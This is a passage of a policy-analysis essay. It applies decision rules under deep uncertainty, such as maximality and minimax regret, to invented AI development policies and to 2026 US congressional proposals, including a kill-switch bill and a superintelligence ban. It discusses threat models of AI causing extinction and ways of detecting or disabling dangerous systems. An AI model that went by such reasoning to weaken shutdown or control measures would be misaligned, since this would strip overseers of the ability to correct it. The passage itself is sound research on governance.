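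Deliberation can be influenced in less visible ways than voting. The organizers choose the experts, set the timetable, and decide whether to describe the policies' effects in deaths or in percentage points of lost potential. The baseline stays in force during the discussion, so anyone who benefits from it has a reason to prolong the discussion. A deadline, with a vote if participants can't agree, limits this advantage. If the participants are randomly selected citizens, they do not answer to an electorate, so a minister or parliament should take responsibility for accepting or rejecting what they recommend.

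Multi-criteria analysis evaluates each option on several separate measures. Wang describes a study in which researchers simulated hundreds of policies for allocating donated livers in the United States. They recorded deaths, differences in access between regions, transport distances and how sick the recipients were. They set aside the policies that did worse than another on some measure and better on none, and left the choice among the rest to policymakers. Wang contrasts this with self-driving cars, which usually combine safety, comfort and progress into one score. Engineers choose the weights because those weights work well in tests, and nobody claims that the weights represent a defensible ethical judgement.

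The approach used for livers would eliminate none of the five AI policies, because each policy that causes more deaths also carries less risk. Eliminating Race and Ban requires at least a range of exchange rates. Combining the measures into one score produces a definite answer, but that answer can depend on options nobody wants. In one common method, the analyst scores the best option on each measure 0 and the worst 1, adds each option's scores, and picks the option with the lowest total.

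| Menu | Difference between most and fewest deaths | Difference between highest and lowest risk | Implied w | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All five policies | 3.05 billion | 8 points | 0.38 | Pause |
| Without Ban | 2.05 billion | 7 points | 0.29 | Fast |

Equal weights are a value judgment because they treat the whole difference in deaths as exactly as important as the whole difference in risk. Removing Ban changes both differences and therefore changes the exchange rate between deaths and risk. An official can therefore get Pause by keeping Ban on the list or Fast by removing it, even though everyone agrees that Ban is worse than Pause. The official can then present the result as a technical finding for which nobody is politically responsible. Analysts can make this harder by publishing the implied value of w and showing which policy wins at each rate in the range.

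### A duty to give reasons

Any of these procedures can be combined with a duty to give reasons, though that duty does not itself select a policy. In 1923 the British judge Lord Hewart declared that justice must be seen to be done. One practical reason is that people are more willing to accept a decision they can see is fair. Sen thinks the deeper reason is that if other people try their best and still cannot see how a judgement is just, that casts doubt on the judgement itself.

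For the five policies, the government could state which options it considered and what baseline it used. For each policy it rejected, it could name the alternative that was better at every acceptable exchange rate. For the policy it chose, it could state the range of rates at which that policy is best and why it chose that policy from the permissible set. If it chose Fast, it would have to defend rates below one third or give some other reason. If it chose Staged, it could not cite any rate at which that policy is best. It might appeal to minimax regret, and critics could reply that the policy selected under this rule depends on the unit.

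Courts and auditors can check most of this statement without deciding how to weigh deaths against lost potential. They can find out whether officials left out a policy that everyone preferred, or whether two ministries relied on incompatible rates. The final choice among permissible policies remains political, so a minister whom voters or parliament can remove should answer for it.

Officials may still decide first and invent the reasons later. This is harder if they must publish the menu of options, the baseline and the range of rates before the vote, lottery or scoring. Early publication also gives opponents time to propose a missing option, such as the version of Pause that exempts medical systems.

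## What the rules imply for AI development

Whether maximality favours caution depends mostly on which exchange rates a government accepts. In the invented example of five policies, the rule can require any policy except Staged, which is never the best.

| Acceptable values of w | Policies that maximality permits |
|---|---|
| 0.01 to 0.04 | Race |
| 0.1 to 0.3 | Fast |
| 0.1 to 0.38 | Fast, Pause |
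| 0.1 to 0.5 | Fast, Staged, Pause |
| 0.4 to 0.5 | Pause |
| 2 to 10 | Ban |
| 0.01 to 2 | All five |

The best policy changes at rates of 0.05, one third and 1, so the rule leaves a choice only if the range includes at least one of these rates.

Moral theories give values of w that vary much more than these ranges do. If a government cares only about people who are already alive, and lost potential means that all eight billion of them die, each percentage point of risk is as bad as 80 million deaths. Then w is 0.08 and Fast is the best policy. If the government instead counts a million billion future lives, w is 10,000 and Ban is best. A government that accepts both values of w, and every value between them, can rule out only Race.

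In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) works out the first of these views in detail. He compares building superintelligence to risky heart surgery, because people who refuse it will die anyway, only later. Suppose people have 40 years left on average, and superintelligence would either kill everyone at once or cure ageing and raise life expectancy to 1,400 years. Launching it increases life expectancy if the risk of death, x, satisfies (1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, so x must be below about 97%. If success would add only 20 years, x must be below one third.

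Bostrom leaves future generations out of this calculation, and notes that very long delays can be best if those generations count. So his result supports a low exchange rate only for people who share the view he is examining. A government that accepts several views can treat that rate as one end of the range.

### Estimates of the risk

Even a government that knew w might not know which policy to choose. Pause causes two billion more premature deaths than Fast, so Pause is better only if w times the number of percentage points of risk it removes is more than 2. In the table, the risk under Pause is fixed at 2% and the risk under Fast varies.

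| Risk of Fast (points) | Risk that Pause removes (points) | Pause is better if w is above |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 1 |
| 6 | 4 | 0.5 |
| 8 | 6 | 0.33 |
| 12 | 10 | 0.2 |
| 22 | 20 | 0.1 |

Suppose the risk of Fast could be anything from 4 to 12 points. At 4 points, Fast is better than Pause at every rate from 0.1 to 0.5, but at 12 points, Pause is better once w exceeds 0.2. If the government settles on w = 0.3, Pause has to remove at least 6.7 points of risk to be better than Fast. It might remove anything from 2 to 10, so maximality still permits both options.

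Sunstein recommends this kind of break-even analysis when regulators know only the range of a rule's benefits. If a rule costs $100 million and its benefits are between $150 million and $5 billion, they should adopt it without worrying about probabilities within the range. With two options, this is the same as maximality. It gives no answer when the range includes the break-even point, as it does for Fast and Pause.

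Published estimates of the danger from AI differ by far more than eight points. In 2020 the philosopher Toby Ord put the chance that unaligned AI would cause an existential catastrophe within a century at about 10%. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky has put the chance of annihilation above 95%. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes continued disagreement. A researcher resigned from the AI company Anthropic with a public warning about existential risk, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down. President Trump dismissed such warnings as a "hoax". Bostrom models a decision maker who does not know how dangerous a new system is by giving equal probability to seven levels of risk, from 1% to 99%. He chose these levels to cover the possibilities, not as a forecast.

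A government cannot tell from these figures how much risk Pause would remove. Someone who thinks disaster is 95% likely with or without a pause has no reason to accept two billion deaths in order to pause. Someone who thinks a pause would reduce the risk from 25% to 1% has a strong reason to accept them, even at w = 0.1.

The estimates also depend heavily on how people divide up the possibilities. *AI Survival Stories* (Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, 2025) describes four ways humanity might survive. Technical barriers could stop AI from becoming extremely powerful, or humanity could ban the research. If powerful systems are built, their goals might keep them from destroying humanity, or people might detect and disable the dangerous ones. Doom requires all four to fail. If each has a 50% chance of failing once the earlier ones have failed, the probability of doom is 0.5⁴, or 6.25%.

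Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, changes this figure without adding any evidence about AI.

| Assumption | Chance of doom |
|---|---|
| Four ways to survive, each with an even chance | 6.25% |
| Half the methods of detecting and disabling dangerous AI need AI with safe goals | 9.4% |
| A third of those methods need such AI, a third need a ban, and a third need neither | 10.4% |
| There is also one unknown way to survive | 3.1% |
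| There are also four unknown ways to survive | 0.39% |

The figures in the second and third rows are higher because some methods of control are unavailable once the earlier protections have failed. Those in the last two are lower because each unknown way to survive gets an even chance of working. Grossi concludes that nobody can sensibly give the probability of doom a number or even a range. This may go too far, since evidence about particular systems can still make some figures unreasonable. But it is a good reason to distrust any estimate that starts from even odds. Sunstein also considers it arbitrary to treat unknown probabilities as equal.

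In *Estimating the probability of AI existential catastrophe*, Dung (2025) argues that the survival-story method may overestimate the danger by overlooking ways people could survive. For instance, there might be many superhuman systems, with the safe ones restraining the others. In their replies to critics, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne accept that their method gives an upper bound, but doubt that it is far too high. They compare it to working out whether a friend will come to a party, where a host who has considered illness, a better party and a cancelled babysitter can safely ignore other reasons for staying away. The comparison offers little reassurance, because hosts know from experience why guests don't come, and nobody has such experience with superintelligence.

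This uncertainty makes a government's choice between Fast and Pause depend on which model it uses. Suppose Pause removes three quarters of Fast's risk, as in the original example. If Fast's risk is 10.4 points, Pause is better once the exchange rate w exceeds about 0.26. If it is 0.39 points, the threshold is about 6.8. A government that takes both models seriously may therefore choose either policy, even if it has settled on a single exchange rate between those values.

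Pause might also fail and leave people in more danger. Grossi suggests that nuclear accidents led countries to stop funding research that might have produced safer reactors, so they still run older, less safe ones. A failed ban on AI research could likewise leave people with outdated methods for controlling the systems that someone builds anyway. Suppose, using invented numbers, that Pause has a risk of 2 points if it holds and 14 if it breaks down, and the death tolls stay the same. If the chance of a breakdown is more than one in six, Pause removes less than 4 points on average, and Fast is better at every rate up to 0.5. An advocate of Pause therefore has to show both that AI is dangerous and that governments can enforce a pause.

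A deeper problem is that people can assign probabilities only to events they have thought of. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) contrasts AI with medicine. Regulators may not know how likely a new drug is to damage the liver, but they know what liver damage looks like and how to detect it. With AI, many possible harms have never happened and nobody has imagined them. The paper proposes that one team write detailed accounts of possible disasters, and that independent insurance experts estimate each one's likelihood and damage. The US government already asks insurers to do something similar for terrorism. In one exercise, they had to estimate their losses from a radioactive car bomb at a particular street corner in Atlanta.

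Thinking through a new disaster could improve a government's credal set without narrowing it. Officials may decide that some higher estimates are reasonable, and maximality will then permit at least as many policies as before. They may also reject some estimates, because a detailed story can show how many unlikely things would have to happen before the disaster.

### The value of waiting

As people learn more, they may be able to give probabilities to outcomes they could previously only list. Sunstein sees this as a possible reason to delay a decision. We can test this idea by adding a sixth policy, Wait, to the example. Under Wait, the government first finds out what w is and then adopts the best policy for that rate. Waiting causes an extra 0.2 billion premature deaths.

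| Policy | Loss at w = 0.1 | Loss at w = 1/3 | Loss at w = 0.5 | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 1.80 | 3.67 | 5.00 | 1.0 |
| Staged | 2.70 | 3.87 | 4.70 | 0.9 |
| Pause | 3.20 | 3.67 | 4.00 | 1.4 |
| Wait | 2.00 | 3.87 | 4.20 | 0.2 |

Minimax regret selects Wait, which is never more than 0.2 billion deaths worse than the best policy. If we measure losses in percentage points of lost potential, Wait only ties with Fast, since both have a maximum regret of 2 points. Maximality permits Wait but does not require it, because Fast is better at low rates and Pause at high ones.

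E-admissibility forbids Wait, however small the loss from delay. At every exchange rate, adopting the best policy immediately saves 0.2 billion more lives than waiting, because someone who already holds that rate has nothing to learn. This is a serious drawback of applying the rule to uncertainty about values, because a government may then accept no loss at all to work out what it values. An epistemicist can avoid the problem by averaging over the possible rates. If rates of 0.1 and 0.5 are equally likely, Wait has an average loss of 3.1, compared with 3.4 for Fast and 3.6 for Pause.

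The case for waiting is stronger when the government expects to learn about the risk. Suppose that w is 0.3 and that the risk of Fast is either 4 or 12 points. A test would reveal which, but it would delay the decision, causing 0.2 billion deaths. Let q be the probability that the risk is 12 points.

| Policy | Expected loss |
|---|---|
| Fast | 2.2 + 2.4q |
| Pause | 3.6 |
| Test first, then choose | 2.4 + 1.4q |

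Testing is the best policy if q is between 0.2 and about 0.86, so maximality requires the test if the acceptable values of q run from 0.25 to 0.75. Every acceptable standard leaves something uncertain that the test would reveal, which is not true in the case of Wait. If values of q near zero were also acceptable, the government could skip the test and choose Fast.

Bostrom reaches a similar conclusion about when to wait. He expects safety research to speed up once developers have a system capable of superintelligence, because they can then study the system itself. The fastest progress might last weeks or months, followed by about a year of slower gains and then diminishing returns. In many versions of his model, the best plan is to reach that stage quickly and pause briefly before deployment, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". When he includes safety tests, the best launch date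 depends on the results, so developers should launch early if the system keeps passing and wait longer if it keeps failing. He adds that tests are useful only if decision makers are willing to act on the results.

The obvious objection to any proposal to wait is that delay is irreversible too, because lifting a pause does not bring back the people who died during it. Bostrom points out that about 170,000 people die every day. If superintelligence could prevent nearly all of those deaths, the 0.2 billion deaths in the example would equal the number caused by a little over three years of waiting.

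Continuing to develop AI can also be hard to undo. Cappelen and colleagues warn of points of no return, because AI becomes harder to remove as an economy relies on it more. They are responding to Vredenburgh, who discusses risks that accumulate gradually in *AI Survival Stories, Types of Risk, and the Precautionary Principle*. If no single year of AI development is dangerous enough to justify a ban, a precautionary government might never impose one. Cappelen and colleagues reply that each year's decision should take account of how it makes later development more likely, and that the total risk will at some point cross whatever limit the precautionary principle sets, though they admit it may be hard to tell when it has. Irreversibility alone therefore doesn't favour either side, and a government has to compare the deaths during a delay with the control it would lose by going ahead.

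### Choosing risks for other people

Maximality is a rule about what an agent's own values and beliefs allow, so a patient who cannot decide between heart surgery and a few more months without it may choose either. The developers of superintelligence are in a different position because they would be choosing for everyone, including people who refused.

Bostrom acknowledges that people have different interests in when to launch. Those who are old, sick or poor have less to lose and should generally prefer an earlier launch. In his simple model, if success would add 20 years to everyone's life, a person with 8 years left would gain from launching at any risk below 71%, while a person with 60 years left would gain only if the risk was below 25%. At a 50% risk, launching would raise the first person's life expectancy by exposing the second to a risk that lowers theirs.

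Some people whose interests Bostrom counts in his model reject its conclusion. Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who was 58 when he responded to Bostrom's paper, calls its case for developing AI quickly abhorrent in present circumstances and worries that AI will kill him before he is 65. Bostrom's calculation may be right about Häggström's life expectancy, but that does not give anyone else permission to gamble on his behalf.

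Requiring a policy to be permissible by the standards of everyone it affects is too strict. Of the five citizens with exchange rates from 0.1 to 0.5, three consider only Fast permissible and two consider only Pause permissible, so no policy meets the requirement. The government still has to adopt one, and keeping the existing policy also affects people who object to it.

On a more moderate view, harms a government imposes count for more than harms it fails to prevent. If the government imposes the risk from AI but only fails to prevent the deaths from delayed medicine, this view raises the exchange rate. If imposed harms count for more than about 3.3 times as much, the range of 0.1 to 0.5 moves entirely above one third, so maximality forbids Fast and permits Pause and Ban.

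This is probably the best argument for caution that an advocate can add to maximality, because it would be a reason to restrict developers even if their own values permitted them to go ahead. Its weak point is the claim that a pause merely fails to save people. If a government forbids companies to build something that would cure a dying patient, it is using force to keep the cure from her, and she can say that this imposes a harm on her too. If she is right, both kinds of harm get the extra weight and the original range returns.

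Compensation is the usual remedy when one party's project endangers another, but it works only if the victims survive and the responsible party can pay. Having to pay compensation could deter AI developers from causing smaller accidents, but nobody would be left to compensate after extinction.

### The proposals before Congress

In late 2026, American politicians were considering a range of policies that ran from voluntary promises to a permanent ban. Several sources describe the main proposals:

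- Lau and colleagues report that leading AI executives signed a safety accord with President Trump. In September, Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills.
- The office of Rep. Ted Lieu, in *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), announced a bill to make developers keep the ability to shut down their most powerful systems.
- Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare three broader bills. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.
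- Barrett (2026), in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*, covers the proposed ban.

| Proposal | Main requirement | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Voluntary safety commitments | Signed on 29 September |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Developers can slow, suspend or shut down their systems | Introduced on 23 July |
| FRONTIER Act | Independent evaluations, but no binding federal safety standards | Revised bill, not law |
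| MONITOR Act | Government approval before release | Introduced on 3 December, not law |
| SAFE AI Act | Government testing before use, binding standards and limits on how fast capabilities grow | Discussion draft, not law |
| Superintelligence ban | Permanent ban and a new Department of Artificial Intelligence | Unveiled on 23 September, not law |

The date for the MONITOR Act comes from a news release by Senator Adam Schiff, which Targeted News Service republished. The SAFE AI Act's sponsors had already published an outline in November, which Rep. Sara Jacobs's office announced in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). Hashim and colleagues also report that the White House gave developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors, so the voluntary approach was becoming more demanding.

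These proposals only loosely resemble the five policies. The accord is near Race or Fast, the MONITOR and SAFE AI Acts are closer to Staged, and the superintelligence ban is closest to Ban. Nobody knows how many deaths each would cause by delaying medicine, or how much risk each would remove.

Maximality is most useful here for judging additions to a policy. Suppose a kill switch would reduce the risk of lost potential by a tenth of a percentage point. At w = 0.1, that is as good as preventing 10 million deaths. Provided any delay causes fewer deaths than this, a law with the kill switch is better than the same law without it at every acceptable rate. But this holds only if the switch reduces the risk by at least a tenth of a point under every acceptable probability function. Developers might take more chances if they believed they could always shut a system down. If that effect could plausibly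 outweigh the benefit, maximality no longer requires the switch.

The licensing bills are harder to judge because E-admissibility forbids Staged at 2.2 billion deaths but would permit it below 2.0 billion, and no forecast of a licensing system's effects is accurate enough to tell these cases apart. The rule is therefore no reason to dismiss such a system as an unprincipled compromise.

The SAFE AI Act is also a sequence of policies, because most of its measures would begin only after 18 months. Hashim and colleagues consider this delay its biggest problem, given how fast AI is advancing. But the Commerce Secretary would almost immediately get the power to issue emergency halting orders. If Congress is comparing whole plans, it should compare the bill with one that starts sooner, and ask whether the halting orders would be enough to prevent a point of no return in the meantime.

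Supporters of strict regulation can use maximality to defend any bill that is best on some acceptable standard. They can also argue that testing before release is an inexpensive way to learn about risks, and that companies should not resolve uncertainty about everyone's future in their own favour. To show that Congress must pass the bill, they need a further premise, such as a rule that compares the policies maximality permits by their worst cases or gives priority to avoiding one kind of catastrophe.

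Opponents can defend Fast in the same way, by pointing to exchange rates and risk estimates on which it is best. They can add that every delay harms sick people, and that an American pause might fail if other countries continue. Cappelen and colleagues similarly argue that a European ban would have little effect on the total danger if the United States and China carried on. But opponents cannot use deep uncertainty to show that Congress must leave developers alone, because the same uncertainty makes it hard to show that regulation is worse. Both sides may also feel that maximality ignores which option their evidence favors, as it did for the agent who put the chance that a pause would help between 0.45 and 0.65.

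The case against a ban is strongest if the ban is permanent. In the example, Pause is better than Ban at every exchange rate below 1, and a government that paused development could still restart it if safety research succeeded. Supporters of a ban can reply that a later Congress could repeal it, so in practice it would work like a pause with no end date. They would then have to explain what evidence should lead to repeal. Those who think w is far above 1, because they count an enormous number of future lives, can defend a truly permanent ban, but only if the good future they hope to protect does not depend on superintelligence.
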